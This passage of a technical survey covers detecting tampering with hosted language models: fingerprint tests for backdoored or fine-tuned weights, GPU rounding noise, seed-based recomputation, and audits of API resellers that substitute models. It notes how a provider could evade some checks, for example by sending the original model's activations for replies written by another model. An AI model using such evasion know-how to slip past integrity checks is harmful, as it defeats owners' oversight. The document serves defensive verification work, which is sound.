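Pearson's statistic is unreliable when the expected counts are small (a common rule of thumb is that they should be at least five), and the entropy penalty often makes them small. With 0.1% of the probability outside the set, the expected number of outside tokens after 60 answers is 0.06. A single outside token then adds (1 − 0.06)² / 0.06, or 14.7, to the statistic, which is enough by itself to raise an alarm. An unaltered model has about a 6% chance of producing one in 60 answers, so Rule P can undo the limit of 11 set by Rule E. The measured false positive rates were lower, at 0.24% to 1.52% for one prompt, perhaps because outside tokens were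 usually rarer than in this example.

### The false-positive bound

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee about false positives. They state that an unaltered model gives an answer other than its most likely token with probability at most

H / log |V|.

This bound is false. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log |V| is 11.8, so the bound is 0.325/11.8, or 2.8%, but the model picks the second token 10% of the time.

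For a given entropy, the chance of another answer is greatest when the remaining probability sits on very few tokens. The proof assumes it is greatest when that probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens, but the chance is smallest in that case, because spreading the probability out raises the entropy a lot.

The entropy in nats, without the division, is a valid bound. If p* is the probability of the most likely token, then

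1 − p* ≤ −log p* ≤ H.

The first inequality holds for any probability. The second holds because H is the average of −log p_y over all tokens, and −log p* is the smallest of those values. In the example, the bound is 32.5%, which is above the true 10%. This bound is also much stricter than the false one. To guarantee a rate of at most 1%, the owner needs a prompt with an entropy below 0.01, whereas under the false bound about 0.12 would appear to be enough.

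RESF's measured false positive rates don't depend on this bound, because Rules E and P don't flag every answer other than the favourite. But the error matters to an owner who uses the bound to decide which prompts are stable enough.

### Detection by type of tampering

Hu and colleagues tested RESF on five models of the same sizes and families as those used to test ESF, with similar kinds of tampering. The ranges below cover all five models and, for fine-tuning, both harmless training data and backdoors. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

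| Type of change | ESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 72.0–100% | 100% | 75.3–89.4% | 99.99–100% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 45.6–95.8% | 99.6–100% | 50.4–73.8% | 99.99% |
| LoRA | 56.2–86.6% | 99.8–100% | 32.0–64.1% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43.4–66.2% | 99.2–100% | 37.9–82.3% | 97.0–99.99% |
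| 4-bit quantization | 55.6–81.2% | 99.6–100% | 62.1–86.4% | 99.99–100% |
| Replacement by another model | 66.6–100% | 99.8–100% | 64.3–93.3% | 99.99–100% |

LoRA was the hardest change for RESF to detect, probably because it alters the model so little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how far training moved the weights of a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. After one step, full fine-tuning moved them about 3,000 times as far as LoRA did, and after 16 steps, about 1,400 times as far.

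Even after only ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data, however, testing with one RESF prompt detected 37.7% of altered models, and testing with five detected 98.8%.

RESF's detection rates with five prompts are higher than its rates with one prompt can explain. For LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt detected 37.9% of altered models. If five randomly chosen prompts each had that chance independently, at least one would detect the change in about 91% of checks (1 − 0.621⁵), but the reported rate is 98.8%. ESF could exceed an estimate like this because it picks prompts that complement each other, but RESF's experiments picked prompts at random.

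The false positive rate doesn't fit either. On the same model, it fell from 1.52% with one prompt to 0.54% with five. Counting any single alarm as tampering should have raised the rate to about 7%. Requiring several alarms would have lowered it, but also lowered detection. No way of combining five separate yes-or-no verdicts can produce both results.

Pooling the answers to all five prompts into one large test might achieve this. But in both the paper and its appendix, Hu and colleagues describe the procedure only for a single prompt and don't explain how they combined five. The single-prompt rates are therefore a safer guide. An owner who treats any alarm as tampering should expect to detect around 91% of these LoRA changes, not 99%, with a false positive rate of several percent.

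RESF also needs many more queries. Each prompt that detects no change takes 100 queries, so checking an unaltered model with five prompts takes 500, compared with five for ESF. Five hundred short queries cost very little, but a host could easily notice the same strange prompt arriving 100 times. Despite the extra queries, a single RESF prompt detected fewer LoRA changes than a single ESF prompt on each of the five models. RESF's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the service limiting its choices to 50 tokens.

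RESF can also use three tokens of each reply instead of one, which raised the share of LoRA backdoors that a single prompt detected in Qwen2.5-0.5B from 42.3% to 68.9%. The owner has to repeat the whole search for each extra token, so this takes about three times as much preparation.

### Separating the model from its temperature

Changing the temperature can alter a model's replies more than switching to another model of the same family. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, measured this on 41 models, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions of replies and 1 for completely separate ones. The average distance between a model's replies at temperature 1.0 and at 0.8 was 0.975, compared with 0.943 between two different models of the same family.

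RESF's fitted β handles a lower sampling temperature well, because lowering the temperature concentrates the recorded probabilities in a predictable way. A higher temperature is harder to handle because it makes every rare token more likely, although Hu and colleagues justify Rule E by claiming that temperature cannot give probability to unseen tokens. Suppose a single unseen token has a probability of 0.1% at the recorded temperature of 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increases its probability to about 0.8% and the chance of a false alarm within 11 answers from 1% to 8%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the average false positive rate rose from 1.53% at 0.7 to 2.12% at 1.0.

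Detection gets worse at low temperatures because a model with one dominant answer gives it nearly every time at a temperature of 0.1, both before and after tampering. Five prompts were still enough to detect at least 84.7% of backdoored models at 0.1, but the rates were well below those at 0.7.

*DistDNA* handles unknown settings by recording references at several settings. It asks 20 ordinary prompts four times each, converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the most similar reference. This identified the right model out of 115 in 81.3% of cases. Four replies per prompt only roughly show how a model responds, so even two sets of replies from the same model differ. Random sampling increases the squared distance between sets by an average amount that halves when the number of replies doubles.

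*One Token Is Enough* (2026) also works from text alone. It prompts models for single-token answers and relies on their known biases, such as the numbers they tend to pick when asked for a random one.

Both methods are better suited to detecting a replaced model than a slightly altered one. In the *DistDNA* experiment, the correct model was always on the list of candidates. A lightly fine-tuned copy that wasn't on the list would probably match the original most closely, and the owner would not notice the change.

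### Looking for ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, take the opposite approach to RESF and look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. They show that these prompts become extremely sensitive at low temperatures. When only two tokens matter, the strength of the signal from a small change is proportional to

p(1 − p) / T²,

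where p is the probability of one of the tokens and T is the temperature. At a tie, p stays at one half, so lowering T from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the signal by 100. If the logits differ by 1, the likelier token's probability rises from 73% to 99.995% over the same range, and the signal falls by a factor of about 43.

This helps explain why RESF detects less at low temperatures. It also suggests that the entropy penalty may count against useful prompts. Rule E needs little probability outside the recorded set. A prompt that splits evenly between two tokens can meet that condition perfectly, and Rule P could then test for a shift between them, but RESF penalises this prompt because its entropy is 0.69. Hu and colleagues' comparison of objectives doesn't show whether the penalty helps or hurts here, since the gradient score avoids ties even without it.

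The method, B3IT, finds ties by trial and error. It sends random short prompts to the API three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each selected prompt 50 times to establish a baseline. For later checks, it sends five prompts three times each and measures how far the answer frequencies have moved from the baseline.

Fifteen answers are few enough for chance to matter. When two tokens are exactly tied, an unaltered model gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. Flagging every missing token would therefore cause many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead average the differences over all five prompts.

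B3IT was tested on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, altered by fine-tuning, pruning or random noise. The score was the chance that an altered model looks more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. B3IT scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step. At the same cost, the best rival method that used only text scored 0.61. The tests didn't compare B3IT with ESF or RESF, and a score of this kind can't be converted into a detection rate without choosing a false positive rate.

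B3IT needs no access to the weights, so customers can use it too. But its baseline comes from the hosted model itself, so it can detect only changes made after the first queries. The owner could look for ties in the reference model instead, but an exact tie depends partly on how a particular machine rounds numbers. In tests of commercial services, Chauvin and colleagues found that the odds of a tie at one provider were about 2.4 times as high when another provider of the same model had one, but a second tie was still far from certain.

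### Larger models

The largest model in the ESF and RESF tests has 8 billion weights, and the largest that Chauvin and colleagues altered has 9 billion. The owner of a model with 100 billion weights would be relying on a method that nobody has tested at that size. Preparing the prompts would also take much more GPU memory. ESF used 66 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B, so a model with 100 billion weights would need around 800 gigabytes if memory grows in proportion.

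Some evidence suggests that suitable prompts exist for larger models. Chauvin and colleagues searched for ties on 131 commercial endpoints serving 78 models, and found at least one tie on 78% of the endpoints. They could not measure a detection rate for these endpoints because only the providers know which models had changed.

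## How is tampering told apart from numerical noise and legitimate updates?

An unaltered language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with sampling switched off, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the result. An owner who treats every mismatch as tampering will therefore raise false alarms. Updates the owner approved also change the outputs, and an output check flags them just as it would an attack.

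### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

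A language model adds up thousands of products for almost every number it computes. The GPU programs that do this are called kernels, and many of them split a long sum into parts. The split depends on the batch size, which is the number of queries the server is processing together. With a single query, a kernel may divide each sum among several of the GPU's cores to keep them all busy, whereas with 200 queries it can give each core whole sums. These two methods round differently, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is.

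Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that LLM outputs vary because GPU cores finish in a random order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found one exception, a kernel for certain quantized models that adds partial results in the order they arrive.

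Otherwise, Cankaya got the same results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the work among GPUs were the same. Even cards rented from two different companies gave identical results. The number of other queries in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the kernel for attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other) and the GPU model, while batch size usually had a smaller effect.

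### A thousand identical queries

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. An owner who had recorded that reply and required an exact match would have raised a false alarm in 92% of checks.

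All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two replies differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, so the rest can differ as well.

Noise can also change the substance of an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

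Checking only the first token would have found no difference between the Feynman replies, but that prompt was an ordinary one. Sensitive samples are often more fragile because many methods select inputs on which two answers are nearly tied. In the two-weight model, the label changes to "yes" when the output rises above 2.05. Suppose that noise can move the output by 0.001 and that tampering moves it by 0.12. Noise alone can then flip the label of an input with an output of 2.0495, while an input with an output of 2.00 is safe from noise but still changes its label after tampering. The best distance from the threshold is therefore larger than the noise but smaller than the effect of the tampering.

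B3IT, the method that looks for exact ties, probably depends on this noise. At temperature zero the software should always pick the top token, so a prompt that gets two different answers probably has a tie that rounding breaks differently from run to run. A new GPU type could change how often each answer appears. Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT to detect changes from any cause, and they list GPU selection and new versions of Nvidia's software as possibilities. This suits a customer who wants to know about any change, but an owner looking for tampering will get extra alarms.

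### Removing the noise

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size. To sum over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and fewer parts when it is busy, while a batch-invariant kernel could always use three parts of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

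This slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. On a test server with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes of this kind. Providers have had good reason not to switch them on for one customer. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%.

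Newer systems are much faster. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the batches instead of replacing the kernels, and had 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant serving. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

These modes also don't remove all the noise. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batching, the splitting of long prompts and the reuse of earlier results. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, but with the same attention kernel it passed only 209 on Gemma 3 4B. Vosti, the team's own serving program, passed every comparison on seven models, but it runs more slowly than ordinary serving.

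Even a deterministic server gives the same bits only on a fixed combination of hardware and software, so the outputs may still differ if the owner runs the reference model on a different type of GPU. Using 32-bit numbers reduces these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found almost no variation at this precision. However, the weights then take up twice as much memory as in the usual 16-bit formats, so few providers are likely to offer this for large models.

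### Tolerances and repeated queries

An owner who can't remove the noise can ignore small differences. Docena and colleagues report tampering only if the difference between the two outputs reaches a detection threshold β:

|f_θ′(v) − f_θ(v)| ≥ β.

The backdoor in their test changed the output thousands of times as much as a harmless change in precision did, so a wide range of thresholds could separate the two. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), whose method recomputes parts of a model on trusted hardware, also found that meaningful tampering changed the results several orders of magnitude more than rounding did.

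Both comparisons use numerical outputs. If the API returns only labels or tokens, the owner has to build the tolerance into the choice of test inputs. The owner could run candidate inputs on the reference model with several GPU types and batch sizes, and discard any whose answer changes. This makes the check less sensitive, because the inputs closest to a tie between answers are the most likely to be discarded.

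A tolerance can also let small amounts of tampering through. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) measured this for model files. Quantizing the same model on two different systems can produce slightly different weights even without tampering. The paper's rule flags a model if more than 0.19% of its weights differ noticeably, which was the highest share in five comparisons of untampered copies. The rule detected every model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been tampered with. The BadEngram backdoor changed 0.019% of its model's parameters, about a tenth of that.

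Repeating a query helps distinguish tampering from noise that varies between queries. In the Feynman experiment, the rarer continuation, "New York City", appeared 0.8% of the time. If each reply were independent, an unaltered model would give it three times in a row only about once in two million attempts. A tampered model that now preferred it would do so nearly every time. The owner should spread the queries over the day, since queries sent together may share the same batch size and therefore the same rounding. Repetition doesn't help if the provider has moved the model to another type of GPU, because the new rounding may produce the same wrong answer every time.

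### Recomputing answers with a shared seed

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of the randomness of sampling by controlling the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. With the same seed, two computers generate the same draws. The check works like this:

1. The owner sends a prompt and a seed to the hosted model.
2. For each token, the provider's software generates random noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. It returns the token with the highest total. This is a standard way to sample, and it gives each token its usual probability.
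3. The owner feeds the prompt and the complete reply into the reference model, which computes the logits for every position in a single pass. This is several times faster than generating the reply.
4. The owner adds the same noise to these logits and finds the token that the reference model would have chosen at each position.
5. The owner scores each token in the reply, averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

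If the reference model would have chosen token r and the host returned token h, the score is

δ = (ℓ_r + T·g_r) − (ℓ_h + T·g_h),

where ℓ is a token's logit, T is the temperature and g is the noise. The score is zero when the tokens are the same.

In the earlier prompt, "Yes" has a probability of 60%, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%, which correspond to logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. If the temperature is 1 and the seed produces noise of 0.20, 1.50 and −0.30, the totals are 1.99, 2.60 and −0.30, so an unaltered model must answer "Sure". "Yes" would get a score of 0.61, even though it is the most likely answer and would look normal without the seed.

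Rounding can still change the answer if the two highest totals are almost equal, but the score is then close to zero. A token that the reference model's top-k or top-p setting would have excluded gets an infinite score, so Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores to prevent a few tokens from dominating the average.

The method needs many tokens because most of them match even when the model has changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, unaltered copies on different hardware matched the reference on about 99% of tokens, and a copy with 4-bit weights matched on 92%. In a 300-token reply, that is about three mismatches for an unaltered copy and 24 for the 4-bit copy.

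A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. It compares activations, the intermediate values inside the model. Each token has thousands of these, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix that compresses them to between 2 and 32 numbers, and sends those with the reply. The owner compresses the reference model's activations the same way and measures the distance between the two lists. This compression roughly preserves distances, so a large difference between the activations remains detectable.

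Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three models tested. The scores below use the same scale as B3IT's, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, but they count only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%. The cache in the second row holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Change | DiFR, 300 tokens | DiFR, 3,000 tokens | DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 4 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
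|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The token version failed to detect the small temperature change because the honest runs came from several hardware setups, and the differences between those setups hid the change. When the owner and the provider used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

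The results depend heavily on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. Its average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for the copy with 4-bit weights. They left these runs out of the main comparison because they considered the differences too large to count as noise. This is reasonable, but an owner whose provider uses Hugging Face's software would have to count such runs as honest, and would then find quantization much harder to detect.

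### What DiFR asks of the provider

The provider has to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it turns the seed into sampling noise. Its sampling code is typically a few dozen lines long, and providers that use vLLM already have the necessary functions. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so the owner can run the check without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could then use the original model only for queries at temperature zero.

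If the provider won't share seeds, the owner can measure how improbable the reply's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. Detecting changes such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as it does with seeds. This check is also easy to evade. In one test, adjusting a quantized model's temperature made its average match the original's, and detection dropped almost to chance.

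Activation-DiFR doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to change its software and send extra data. It also has a serious gap, because the activations show only that the original model processed the text. A provider could write the reply with an altered model, run the original model on that reply and send the correct activations. Running both models would remove any savings from using a cheaper one, so the check is a good deterrent against cost-cutting, but it may not deter a saboteur who is willing to pay for both.

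Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, wrong settings and simulated software bugs, but not backdoors or edited facts. A backdoor or an edited fact might affect only a few tokens in thousands of replies, so averaging over a large batch could easily hide it.

### Updates that the owner approved

An output check can detect a change to the model, but the outputs don't show whether anyone approved it. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model to stop recommending a drug that regulators have withdrawn. An intruder could make the same change to the weights without permission. The two models would give identical outputs, so a check against the old fingerprint would give the same result for both.

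The owner therefore needs a new fingerprint for every release, and a record of what the release contains. A useful record would include:

- the hashes of the weights, configuration and tokenizer files
- the number format and any quantization
- the sampling limits and any standing instructions that the service adds to each prompt
- the GPU type, the number of GPUs that share the model, and the versions of the serving software and its kernels
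- the fingerprint and its false positive rate on unaltered copies
- the name of the person who approved the release and the time it went live

The hardware and software entries matter because routine maintenance can look like tampering. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to the kernel libraries changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, but minor firmware differences did not change them.

Cankaya also proposes recording the batch size for each step of the computation, which adds one number per step. With that number and the other details, a verifier could reproduce the results bit for bit and would need no tolerance. The verifier might not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of several Nvidia GPUs, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Exact reproduction would let an owner detect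 much smaller changes, provided the host kept honest records.

When a check fails, the owner can see whether an approved release came out around that time. A matching date is weak evidence on its own, because an attacker could wait for a planned update and add another change to it. The owner should also test the hosted model against the new release's fingerprint, which the approved model will match and a model with further changes may not. It also helps to keep old fingerprints, since a match with one suggests the host is still serving an earlier version. The owner should store these records where the people who can change the hosted model cannot edit them.

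### How often an alarm is real

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms if the owner runs many checks. RESF's reported rate with five prompts was 0.54% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. At that rate, an organisation that checks 200 unaltered models once a day would get about one false alarm a day (200 × 0.0054), or 394 a year. The true rate may be higher. RESF's single-prompt rate implies 7.4%, which would produce about 15 false alarms a day.

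Suppose an attacker alters one of the 200 models once a year, and that a check detects the change 98.8% of the time, RESF's reported rate for LoRA on the same model. The probability that a given alarm is real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of checks that involve an altered model. Counting only the first check after the attack, π is one in 73,000. The result is 0.25%, so only about one alarm in 400 is real.

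The owner can improve these odds by repeating the check with new prompts after every alarm. If the errors are independent, a second check reduces false alarms from 394 a year to about two, and 31% of the remaining alarms are real. After a third check, 99% are real. At 500 queries per RESF check, the two extra checks add at most 1,000 queries per alarm.

The errors are not independent if they have a lasting cause. For example, a model might fail all three checks without any tampering because the provider has moved it to a new type of GPU. Before treating the alarm as an attack, the owner would need the provider's record of the move and should rerun the reference model on the same type of GPU.

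## What have output checks of commercial model services found?

Output checks have found that many commercial services give different answers from the model they advertise, and that many change without notice, but the checks have seldom shown why. In three audits from 2024 to 2026, 29% to 46% of endpoints (each is one model at one provider's API) failed a comparison with a trusted source. None of the audits showed that anybody had altered a model maliciously.

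The auditors usually had less access to the model than its owner has. A customer of GPT-5 or Claude does not have the weights, so they cannot compute the gradients needed to build sensitive samples. They can only compare the service's answers with those from a deployment they trust, usually the developer's own API, or with answers the service gave earlier. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the usual suspicion that a provider bills for one model and covertly runs another.

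### Comparing two samples of text

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Take the earlier prompt to which the reference model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%, and suppose a service gives these answers 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The customer doesn't know these probabilities but can estimate how often two answers match:

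- Two reference answers match 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).
- Two answers from the service match 36% of the time.
- A reference answer matches one from the service 38% of the time.

If the two sources were the same, these three rates would be equal. The test adds the two within-source rates and subtracts twice the between-source rate, so identical sources give zero on average. Here the result is 0.46 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06.

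To find out whether chance could produce 0.06, the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value that high, the customer reports a difference, with a false positive rate of 5%. A value of 0.06 would be no evidence of a difference with ten answers from each source, but strong evidence with 100 from each.

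Two long answers are almost never identical, so comparing them requires a looser definition of a match. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "Take one tablet daily" and "Take two tablets daily" match at two of four positions. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that average counts replace matching rates. Statisticians call the result the maximum mean discrepancy.

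Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves. They had each model continue 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times each, then compared the 250 continuations with 250 from the original model. The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which skews a model's choice of words so that its owner can recognise the text. The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which most users wouldn't mind. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the test passages were unrelated to code.

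### Llama models in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Because Llama's weights are public, the researchers could run the reference themselves, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from both.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The Bedrock endpoints served Llama models offered by Amazon, not models imported by customers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would be expected to produce less than one false alarm if all 31 endpoints were faithful. Testing the most expensive endpoint cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts.

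The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Gao and colleagues concluded that Perplexity's answers were less varied. In one example, where the models continued a passage about a book, Meta's version gave varying publishers and dates, while Perplexity's gave the same publisher and year all three times. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because a lower temperature than the one requested could have the same effect on unaltered weights.

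Passing the test is also hard to interpret. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. Either the tested endpoints weren't quantized or the test missed it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper says that the company did not see the results before publication.)

### Gateways

By 2026, researchers had turned their attention to gateways, intermediaries that sell access to many developers' models through a single API. Customers can't see where a gateway sends their requests. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, which they did not name.

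Their tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions on contest mathematics, graduate-level science, geography and recent events. It records features of each answer, such as whether it is correct, how many reasoning steps it has and whether it contains mathematical formatting, and ignores most of the wording. The researchers trained classifiers on these features, using answers from the official APIs of 24 models. They then used 275 answers per model to measure what share of each gateway's answers the classifiers attributed to the advertised model.

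| Advertised model | Official API | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 54.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 97.1% | 58.2% | 97.1% |

A rate of 13% is hard to explain if the gateway was serving GPT-5 with normal settings. Rates in the middle of the range are much more ambiguous. At 70%, the gateway might be sending about a third of requests to another model, or it might be adding hidden instructions that make some genuine GPT-5 answers look unfamiliar to the classifiers. The researchers trained the classifiers on answers collected under one fixed group of settings, so it is unclear how well they work on answers produced under other settings.

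Lin and colleagues also held a 25-turn conversation with each model, five times per gateway, and asked at the end for a preference that the user had mentioned and later changed. The official GPT-4o answered correctly every time. The version served through one gateway did so in only two of the five conversations. The gateway could have switched to a weaker model, or it could have dropped the early part of the conversation to save tokens.

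The billing results are easier to interpret. Two of the ten gateways charged more for GPT-4o than their own prices and token counts implied, by 7.6% and 62.8%.

### Resellers in restricted regions

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These are resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official API is unavailable, and don't disclose how they get access. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, and audited eight models at three of them.

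The researchers used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. It sends a fixed set of queries and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutions. A 3% false-alarm rate would account for only about one of the eleven mismatches.

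The individual matches are more doubtful than the total. Four of the eleven pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a swap that would be unlikely to save money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, scored 3% on it. LLMmap picks the closest entry in its library even when none is very close, so a match with GLM-4-9B may show little more than that the answers were unlike GPT-5's.

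A correct match doesn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but there it answered about 37% of medical licensing exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or shortened the model's reasoning to cut costs. If so, the resellers were running the right weights in a way that made the service dangerous to use for medical advice.

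Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for cases where an endpoint is sold under one name but its answers match another model's. They add that the term does not establish what the operator intended. A reseller may have bought access from somebody else who made the switch.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A reseller can add instructions to a prompt or change the temperature for ordinary business reasons, which changes the output text even if the model is the right one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, a test that tries to ignore such differences. It uses facts that a model only just knows.

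One of its questions is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a chemical that few people look up. GPT-5.4 consistently answers 126 °C. The question is useful whether or not that is correct, as long as GPT-5.4 keeps giving this answer and other models tend to give different ones. Very common facts wouldn't work because every model gets them right, and very obscure ones wouldn't work because even the same model's answers change each time. In tests on four models, each repeated its own answers to questions between these extremes 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

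The auditor needs access only to the official API and the suspect one:

1. Ask the official model to propose obscure numerical facts in areas such as chemistry, astronomy and software history.
2. Ask it each question again with different settings, and keep the questions that always get the same answer.
3. Ask the remaining questions once more and count how many answers have changed. Use this count to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement with itself.
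4. Put the questions to the suspect service, and flag it if it disagrees more often than this limit can explain.

The official Claude Sonnet 4.6 model gave inconsistent answers to about three of 224 questions (1.3%). This measured rate could be low by chance, so the method uses its 99% upper confidence limit, 4.4%. At that rate, an honest service would produce about ten mismatches on average and 16 or more only 4% of the time, so 16 mismatches are enough to raise an alarm.

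Fang and colleagues tried 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was cheaper than the advertised one or in the same price class, and KBF detected all of them. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unaltered endpoints in the main experiment, or in 28 more in September 2026. With 44 checks, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. Auditing Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24 and auditing GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67, after a one-off cost of a dollar or two per model to find the questions.

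KBF also worked when the researchers changed the instructions, the background documents in the prompt and the temperature. In 30 such checks on the correct model, it raised no false alarms, while *Model Equality Testing*'s method raised 29. This comparison is a little unfair because Fang and colleagues adapted the older method themselves, and it is designed to detect any difference in the service's answers, including one caused by a new instruction. KBF tests only whether roughly the same model is behind the service.

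KBF may be too tolerant for an owner looking for tampering. None of nine endpoints serving quantized versions failed the test. Fang and colleagues count this as a success because they regard quantization as normal variation between providers. But an owner who had uploaded full-precision weights and expected the provider to serve them would count nine missed alterations.

Fang and colleagues tested 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12 (29%). Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. Every endpoint sold as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash passed.

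There is some evidence of a financial motive. Seven platforms sold Claude at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version of Opus failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one. But with only seven platforms, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy across 24 endpoints, although they were comparing different models and resellers.

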